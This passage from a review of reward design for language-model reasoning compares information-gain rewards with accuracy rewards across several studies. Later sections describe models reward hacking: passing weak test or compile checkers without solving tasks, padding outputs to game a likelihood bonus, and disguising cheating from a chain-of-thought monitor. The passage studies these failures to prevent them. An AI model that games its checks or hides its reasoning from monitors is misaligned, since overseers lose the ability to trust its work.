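| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 / 5.2 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 / 11.0 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

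When models gave their most likely answers, those trained with the log reward scored 0.6 to 3.9 points higher than those trained with the accuracy reward in three of the four comparisons, and slightly lower in the fourth. Neither version of the log reward beat the accuracy reward in that fourth comparison, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every probability-based reward did so here.

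The log reward's lead probably doesn't come from the logarithm. Rewarding the probability of the reference answer, without the logarithm, beat the accuracy reward by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.3 for the log reward. That probability is the chance that a sampled answer would match the reference, so the probability reward has the same average as a simple right-or-wrong reward. The benefit may come from measuring the chance of success directly, which avoids the noise of sampling one answer. The benefit also depends on the group size. The results in the table used 32 thoughts per question. With four, the log reward trailed the accuracy reward by about 1.5 points in three comparisons and led by 2.8 in the fourth.

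The log reward did much worse with sampled answers, scoring 7 to 13 points below the accuracy reward. Part of this gap arises because a model with accurate probabilities will sometimes sample a less likely answer. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and these probabilities are accurate, its most likely answer is right 70 per cent of the time, but a sampled answer is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A user who wants one answer can avoid this loss by taking the most likely tokens.

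The log reward's advantage shows up in perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the reference answer. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token in the answer a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means it typically gave each token a probability of a half. Models trained with the log reward had perplexities between 1.6 and 2.3, compared with 8 to 35 for those trained with the accuracy reward. On DeepScaleR, accuracy training raised the Qwen model's perplexity from 13 to 35.

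The probability reward does little to discourage complete certainty in a wrong answer, because giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0 raises the reward by only 0.01. With the log reward, the penalty grows without limit as the correct answer's probability approaches zero.

### Long answers that no program can check

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained the models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. An exact-match check is useless here, because a good proof can be worded in many ways. The probability reward fails too, because any one wording is very unlikely. If a model typically gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of one third, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁵. A better thought might make the proof a thousand times more likely, but the probability reward would still be practically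 zero, while the log reward would rise by 6.9 nats.

The table shows perplexity on the reference answers. For the "No reasoning" column, the researchers trained the model to predict the answer directly from the question, using ordinary supervised learning. The last column gives the average length of a thought in tokens, before and after training with the log reward. These lengths include about five tokens of formatting.

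| Model and data | Before training | Probability | Log-probability | No reasoning | Length of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

The log reward clearly outperformed the probability reward, but it did so by teaching the models to stop reasoning. Its gradient has one part that makes useful thoughts more likely and another that directly trains the model to produce the reference answer. When the thoughts are nearly empty, only the second part still has much effect, so training with the log reward became almost the same as supervised training and matched its results.

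The collapse probably began because thinking initially made the model's predictions worse. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems from the untrained model, longer thoughts tended to make the reference answer less likely. Penalties for short thoughts kept the reasoning longer but made the predictions worse. When the researchers first taught a model to answer after its own thoughts, its thoughts settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity only matched that of supervised training. They note that in an earlier study, JEPO eventually beat supervised training on long answers when trained about ten times as long with larger batches.

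RLP also rewards log-probability on ordinary text, yet it benefits from long thoughts. One likely reason is that RLP predicts a single token after each thought. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model may do some hidden reasoning in its internal layers while it writes a long answer, which would make a written thought less useful. With only one token to predict, the model has no long answer during which to do this reasoning. RLP also trains only the thoughts, so its update has no supervised part that could dominate.

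### Blending information with correctness

A designer can use both rewards. In *AIPO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) combine information gain with a correctness check and train on only about 10 per cent of the tokens. To find the tokens that matter, they estimate mutual information from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They make this estimate with a fast approximation to a standard measure of statistical dependence.

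Chen and colleagues report accuracy up to 20 per cent higher than strong RLVR methods on five sets of mathematics and science questions. This is the largest gain, so it is weak evidence of the typical gain. The method changes both the reward and the choice of tokens, so comparing it with ordinary RLVR can't show which change helped.

### Right answers with worse reasoning

Final accuracy may also hide harm to a model's reasoning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested this in chess, where a strong program can check each claim. They first trained models on 10,000 examples of analysis in a fixed format. The analysis of each position included several possible moves, a prediction of how play would continue and an estimate of the player's chance of winning. They then trained the models on 50,000 puzzles, either rewarding only the best move or adding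 a reward for correct claims in the analysis. The added reward gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model was worst at.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated chance of winning and the chess program's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often the model chose the move it had rated highest.

| Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Predicted play matches the program | Choice fits the analysis |
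|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| Reward for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Reward for the move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 37.6% | 97.8% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but increased the win-rate error by 46 per cent. The largest increase in error among the four models Kim and colleagues tested was 112 per cent. They found a similar decline in arithmetic in models trained on GSM8K problems.

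This is good evidence that an accuracy reward can make a model's stated reasoning less reliable. It isn't evidence for information rewards, because the better method rewarded claims for being true. An information reward might not have fixed the problem. If the model says the best move gives White a 90 per cent chance of winning when the true figure is 60, the claim still makes that move a more likely answer and could earn a reward. The two rewards also produced almost the same accuracy, so better analysis didn't lead to better moves.

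Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in reward models, which judge other models' responses. In one example, two OpenAI models correctly chose the second of two sets of advertisements. The stronger model, o3, identified that the first set broke a length limit and omitted the product's name. The smaller o3-mini cited the second set's emoji and layout as strengths, and gave none of the four reasons that human experts had listed.

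The researchers measured what share of the experts' reasons a judge gave. Training a judge only to reach the right verdict lowered this share from 25.1 to 21.1 per cent. They then tried a reward that is zero for a wrong verdict and otherwise depends on how well the judge's reasons match the experts', with more credit for matches near the top of the judge's list. If the experts gave two reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match them, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or 0.83. If the second and third match, it is 0.58. Training with this reward raised the share to 37.2 per cent.

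In this study, the judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1 per cent on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, against 70.0 when trained with the verdict reward alone. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0, against 75.7. The researchers also used the larger judges to train another model. That model scored 69.1 on creative writing when trained with the new judge and 62.0 when trained with the verdict-only judge, but the new judge's lead on difficult prompts was within the margin of error.

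Wang and colleagues had to keep the verdict in the reward, because when they rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. The new method also had an advantage in the comparison, since it learned from the experts' written reasons while the other judge learned only from their verdicts. The improvement may therefore come from the extra human information. The method also doesn't reward information gain, in the sense of raising the probability of a correct answer.

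### Compute, tuning and repeated runs

In the mathematics comparison, all the rewards used the same learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose it after trying a few values with the probability rewards, and report that it worked for every variant. The accuracy reward might have done better with its own setting. The penalty for drifting from the original model also had the same coefficient for every reward, but the accuracy reward ran from 0 to 100 and the probability reward from 0 to 1, so the penalty was 100 times as strong for the probability reward, relative to the size of the reward. The log reward needs slightly less computing per thought than the accuracy reward, because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

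Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran each experiment with two seeds. With the accuracy reward, the Qwen model's score on DeepScaleR has a reported uncertainty of 2.4 points, which is larger than most of the differences between rewards when models give their most likely answers. This variation is much too small to explain the gaps in sampled accuracy and perplexity.

RLP's tests against reinforcement pretraining don't isolate the effect of the reward. Its computing estimate also doesn't account for how slow it is to write thoughts. One RLP training step took 2.25 times as long as a supervised training step.

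Most of the models were small, and the mathematics comparison used models of up to 3 billion parameters. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also applied RLP to a 14-billion-parameter model, but compared it only with the same model before training. The choice of reward may matter less for larger models on the same questions, because the log reward's extra weight shrinks as answers become more likely. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 gets almost the same update from either reward, so a useful test of larger models would need questions they usually get wrong.

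## Can the reward rise without new information?

Some of the rewards described earlier could rise without new information. A contributor could duplicate her own report under the Shapley value, a trader could mislead the next trader, and judges could collude. A model that trains alone has other ways to raise its reward without new information, because the reward depends on a measured probability.

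### Dips and recoveries

Suppose a model's reasoning moves the correct answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.6. The two steps change its log probability by −0.916 and 1.099 nats, which add up to 0.182, the same as moving directly from 0.5 to 0.6. A designer may not want to penalize the first step, since wrong turns are often part of solving a problem. But if she rewards only increases, the model receives 1.099. It could receive that amount again each time it went back to 0.2 and returned to 0.6, until it reached the length limit.

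Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose a reward called marginal information gain (MIG). It pays a step only for raising the log-probability above its highest earlier level:

reward for a step = log p after the step − highest log p so far (or 0 if this is negative)

In the example, the first step earns no reward and the second earns 0.182. The rewards always add up to the highest level reached minus the starting level, so a detour does not change the total.

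MIG's drawback is that it rewards the peak probability and ignores any later fall. Suppose the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the model finds the right answer, then falls to 0.3 as the model abandons it. The ordinary gains total −0.511, but the MIG reward is 0.588. Longer reasoning also has more chances to reach a new high by luck. If the measured log-probability varies randomly around an unchanged level, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the expected reward is about 0.09 nats after three steps and 0.15 after ten.

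Wang and colleagues therefore use MIG as only one component of training. The model writes numbered steps, and after each step the researchers measure the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer. They rescale the MIG total, the correctness reward and a format reward separately within each group of eight attempts. MIG affects only the reasoning tokens and has a weight of 0.01, while correctness and format affect the whole response and have a weight of 1. A third component, with a weight of 0.001, trains the model to reproduce its own correct, well-formatted attempts.

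For questions about images, they also check whether the image mattered by comparing the correct answer's log-probability with the real image and with a blank one. They then multiply the MIG and correctness rewards by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 0.38 if the real image makes no difference and 0.88 if it raises the log-probability by 0.5 nats per token.

Although MIG measures each step, every reasoning token in an attempt gets the same credit. The starting level also cancels within the group, as RLP's baseline does. In effect, MIG rewards the model for the highest log-probability it reaches at any point.

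The table shows average percentage scores for 3-billion-parameter models on four sets of text questions and four sets of image questions.

| Training | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Correctness and format | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| Log-probability after all the reasoning | 60.5 | 49.8 |
| MIG and format | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| Full method without reproducing correct attempts | 64.9 | 53.0 |
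| Full method | 65.1 | 59.0 |

MIG without the correctness reward did worse than the correctness reward on both kinds of question. The full method did best, but on images its lead disappeared when the model didn't train on its own correct attempts. Wang and colleagues don't report a run with that extra training and the correctness reward but without MIG, so the results don't show how much MIG contributed.

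When Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on one task at a time, the full method beat the accuracy reward on all eight tasks, by 2.2 to 11 points. Each result comes from a single run, and on six of the tasks every score is a whole-number percentage, which suggests small test sets. They also acknowledge that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the correct answer more likely.

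### When the model scores itself

MIG and *RLPR* (2025) both take their probabilities from the model being trained. *RLPR* uses the model's probabilities for the correct answer's tokens as the reward. A model trained this way might learn to write text that raises its own probabilities but gives another reader no information.

A fixed scorer is not enough if the model also writes the text being scored. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained a model on instructions that a program can check. Responses that passed the check received a bonus if a reference model assigned them a high probability given the request. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. Information gain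 avoids this particular problem by scoring a fixed correct answer, which the model can't rewrite.

### Scoring with a different reader

A more direct test is to have a different model or a person read the text. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, did this with 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. A model read the preceding text and the start of an equation, then forecast the rest. A separate, fixed model measured how much the forecast raised the probability of the actual continuation.

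A forecast might help only by priming the scorer with more text of the right kind. As a control, Ranard replaced the forecast with an equal amount of the paper's earlier text. Forecasts from all three models tested beat this control, with both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Kimi K2.6 as scorers. For a harder control, he trained the Qwen scorer to predict equations from context alone, so that it would already have learned most of what priming could teach it. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still beat this control, but those from the smaller GPT-5.4 nano did not. Some of the smaller model's apparent gain may therefore have been priming.

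Ranard's main score counts any token's log-probability below −2 as −2. Without this limit, a forecast of B + A where the paper has A + B could lose more on one token than it gains on the rest. But the limit makes the score improper. A forecaster who gives an outcome a 0.9 chance expects −0.295 if she reports 0.9 and −0.2 if she claims to be certain. Ranard also didn't train a model on the score, so the controls don't show how a model trained to raise it would behave.

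*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) trains one model using another as a reader. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model writes a solution, and the method cuts it off at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through. A fixed 3-billion-parameter model from the same family then tries to finish it. The first model receives a reward of 1 if the reader reaches the correct answer and 0.1 if its own answer is correct, plus a format reward. This rewards reasoning that helps another model succeed, but it measures success by accuracy rather than information gain.

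The table compares this reward with an ordinary accuracy reward. The first number in each cell is the percentage of single attempts that were correct, and the second is the percentage of questions on which the most common of 64 answers was correct.

| Test | Accuracy reward | With a second reader |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2 / 82.2 | 77.0 / 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.4 / 92.9 | 92.0 / 94.2 |
| AMC23 | 52.8 / 61.7 | 53.5 / 67.5 |
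| AIME 2024 | 11.6 / 18.9 | 14.8 / 21.1 |

Under the accuracy reward, the reader's success rate fell late in training even though the first model's accuracy held steady. This is good evidence that a model's reasoning can become less useful to others without the model becoming less accurate.

The choice of reader matters, however. With a Llama reader of about the same size, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0 per cent, lower than with the accuracy reward. A reader from the same model family as the writer may share some of its habits, so it is only partly independent. A Llama model trained with a Llama reader reached 63.4 per cent accuracy with a 64-answer vote, compared with 59.8 per cent under the accuracy reward, but its single-attempt accuracy was lower, at 45.0 per cent compared with 50.0. Neither this study nor Ranard's tested human readers.

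### Reasoning written with the answer in view

When a model fails every attempt at a question, developers sometimes show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. If the answer starts at a probability of 0.1, reasoning that simply states it can have an information gain of almost 2.30 nats, whereas honest reasoning that raises the probability to 0.6 gains 1.79. But the model got the answer from the prompt, so a high gain doesn't show that the reasoning is a way to find it.

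In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from training on such reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems with and without seeing the answers, and kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer. They then trained one copy of the model on each set of solutions. The table shows each copy's scores as percentages.

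| Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without seeing the answer | 95.4 | 95.1 | 71.7 |
| Written towards a known answer | 90.5 | 78.9 | 44.4 |

The untrained model scored 95.2 on MATH-500, so nearly all of the difference there is damage from the second kind of solution. These solutions were also shorter, but length didn't cause the damage. When Lee and colleagues cut the honest solutions to the same length, the model trained on them still scored 95.0.

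Most of the harm came from the request to work towards the answer. When the model saw the answer but was told to derive it first, the drop in MATH-500 score shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, the drops were 1.3 and 0.7 points. Solutions that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning were the most harmful. A copy trained only on those scored 64.2, while one trained on the rest scored 86.2. The experiment used supervised training, so it shows that learning from reasoning that an information reward would rate highly can do harm, but it doesn't test the reward itself.

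A filter for correct answers can't catch this problem, and asking the model to hide what it knows doesn't reliably prevent it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen et al., 2026) found that telling a model to avoid the answer reduced the overlap in wording but made the answer influence the writing more, because the model had to keep track of what to avoid. Having the model write an abstract outline first reduced this influence. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) asked models to forecast past events as if they didn't know the outcomes. Models trained to reason leaked the most knowledge, even though their reasoning appeared the least affected by it.

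*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews a related method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra material. This training has lowered scores by as much as 17 per cent in relative terms, and the final answer is the riskiest material to show the copy. The simplest defense is to use the correct answer for scoring but never show it to the writer. RLP and the rewards for search agents already work this way.

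### Reasoning that reveals what a model will do

Information rewards can also make reasoning easier to check. Developers sometimes use a second model, called a monitor, to check a model's reasoning for problems, such as a plan to write a program that passes its tests without solving the task. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) asked how much information a monitor needs.

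Let X be the question, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y whether the output cheats. Since Y depends only on the question and the output:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

The left side is what the reasoning reveals about the output. The right side splits this into what the reasoning reveals about cheating and what else it reveals about the output. If the left side is zero, both terms on the right are zero, so reading the reasoning can't help the monitor. But a positive left side doesn't guarantee that reading the reasoning will help. Suppose a model is equally likely to write an honest or a cheating program, and equally likely to write either kind with a loop or with recursion. Reasoning that reveals only the choice between a loop and recursion carries 0.693 nats of information about the program but none about cheating.

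Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the reasoning can raise even a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y;Z|X)). If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats of information about cheating, for example, the improvement can't exceed 20 percentage points. A real monitor may do worse because it misunderstands what the reasoning implies about the output, or because it misjudges whether that output is cheating.

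They then built a reward that encourages reasoning to predict the output. It starts from this estimate:

estimate = log p(output | question, own reasoning) − log of the average p(output | question, reasoning) over the group

The group contains 16 attempts, including the one being scored. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15, the estimate is 1.72 nats. If it has a probability of 0.8 after all 16, the estimate is zero. An output can earn the reward even if it is wrong.

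The researchers divide the estimate by the output's length, multiply it by a constant and cap the result. In the mathematics experiment, the constant is 3 and the cap is 0.1, so raising the estimate above 0.033 nats per token does not increase the reward.

The three tasks used to test the reward had deliberately weak checkers. In the programming task, the checker used two tests that the model could see, so the model could write code that passed only those tests. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the last task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean 4, a formal language, and the checker tested only whether the result compiled. The models could also earn a reward for convincing the monitor that they weren't cheating, which gave them a reason to disguise any cheating.

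Each cell of the table shows the percentage of outputs that cheated, the percentage that were truly correct and the monitor's accuracy.

| Reward | Programs | Mathematics | Lean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checker | 95.7 / 3.3 / 92.5 | 99.1 / 0.6 / 31.9 | 85.1 / 13.6 / 16.0 |
| With the monitor's approval | 72.0 / 25.4 / 28.5 | 96.9 / 1.4 / 6.4 | 98.4 / 0.6 / 0.8 |
| With approval and information | 11.9 / 71.2 / 88.9 | 1.3 / 19.0 / 94.3 | 25.8 / 23.3 / 51.2 |
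| Reliable checker | 7.0 / 78.3 / 92.1 | 2.6 / 23.6 / 90.2 | 7.2 / 34.1 / 78.7 |

Adding the information reward greatly reduced cheating and raised the share of correct outputs on all three tasks. In mathematics, one likely reason is that a stock answer such as −1 is about equally probable after any reasoning, so it earns no information reward. Using a reliable checker still produced more correct outputs.

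The monitor's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because it was high mainly where cheating was rare. In the row with the information reward, a monitor that always answered "not cheating" would have been right about 88 per cent of the time on programs, 99 per cent on mathematics and 74 per cent on Lean 4. The real monitor beat that baseline only on programs, and by less than a percentage point. The results are good evidence that the reward prevents cheating, but they don't show that it helps a monitor catch the cheating that remains.

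Another language model rated how completely the reasoning explained the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with training on the checker and the monitor's approval alone, the information reward raised this rating from 1.67 to 2.60 for programs and from 0.97 to 2.47 for Lean 4, but hardly changed it for mathematics.

A model might raise the estimate by copying its output into its reasoning. In the Lean 4 task, the reasoning contained the complete output in 53 per cent of cases, compared with none after training with the reliable checker. Removing the copied text barely changed the monitor's accuracy, and the model sometimes revised the drafts in its reasoning, so the copying may have been partly useful.

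Anwar and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4 to 55 per cent, and the estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. They don't consider the rise in the estimate meaningful, but it is an increase of about a quarter. Without the hint, the model scored 81.6 per cent on the GPQA science questions, compared with 91.4 per cent when trained on the task reward alone. With the hint, it scored 91.3 per cent, so it is unclear how much the reward lowers accuracy, if at all.

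The estimate uses the trained model's own probabilities, so it doesn't penalize reasoning that only that model can interpret. Anwar and colleagues suggest scoring with another model instead.

### Lucky guesses and flawed checkers

Accuracy rewards can also rise when a model knows no more than before. With the weak mathematics checker, the model earned the task reward on nearly every question while answering fewer than 1 per cent correctly. A reward for raising the correct answer's probability would probably have closed this loophole, since writing −1 doesn't make the correct answer more likely.

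An accuracy reward also gives full credit for a lucky guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, but does not test, that this teaches models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it.

A model can also receive an information reward for a lucky guess. In an example from *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025), a model calculated the answer 177 three times in one solution. It gave the number a probability of 16 per cent the first time and 99.99 per cent the last time, when it was copying its own text. A model that wrote a correct guess into its reasoning could gain 1.83 nats in this way without any new evidence. But if a wrong guess lowered the correct answer's probability from 16 per cent to 1 per cent, and 16 per cent of guesses were right, guessing would lose an average of 2.04 nats. Unlike an accuracy reward, the log score discourages careless guessing on average.

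Checking each step for accuracy can also reward steps that add nothing. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded sentences that were faithful to a source text, and the model learned to write true sentences that added nothing. The researchers then added a penalty for sentences that provide too little information. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a learned step scorer gave high rewards to meaningless steps, and the remedy was to add an ordinary check of the final answer.
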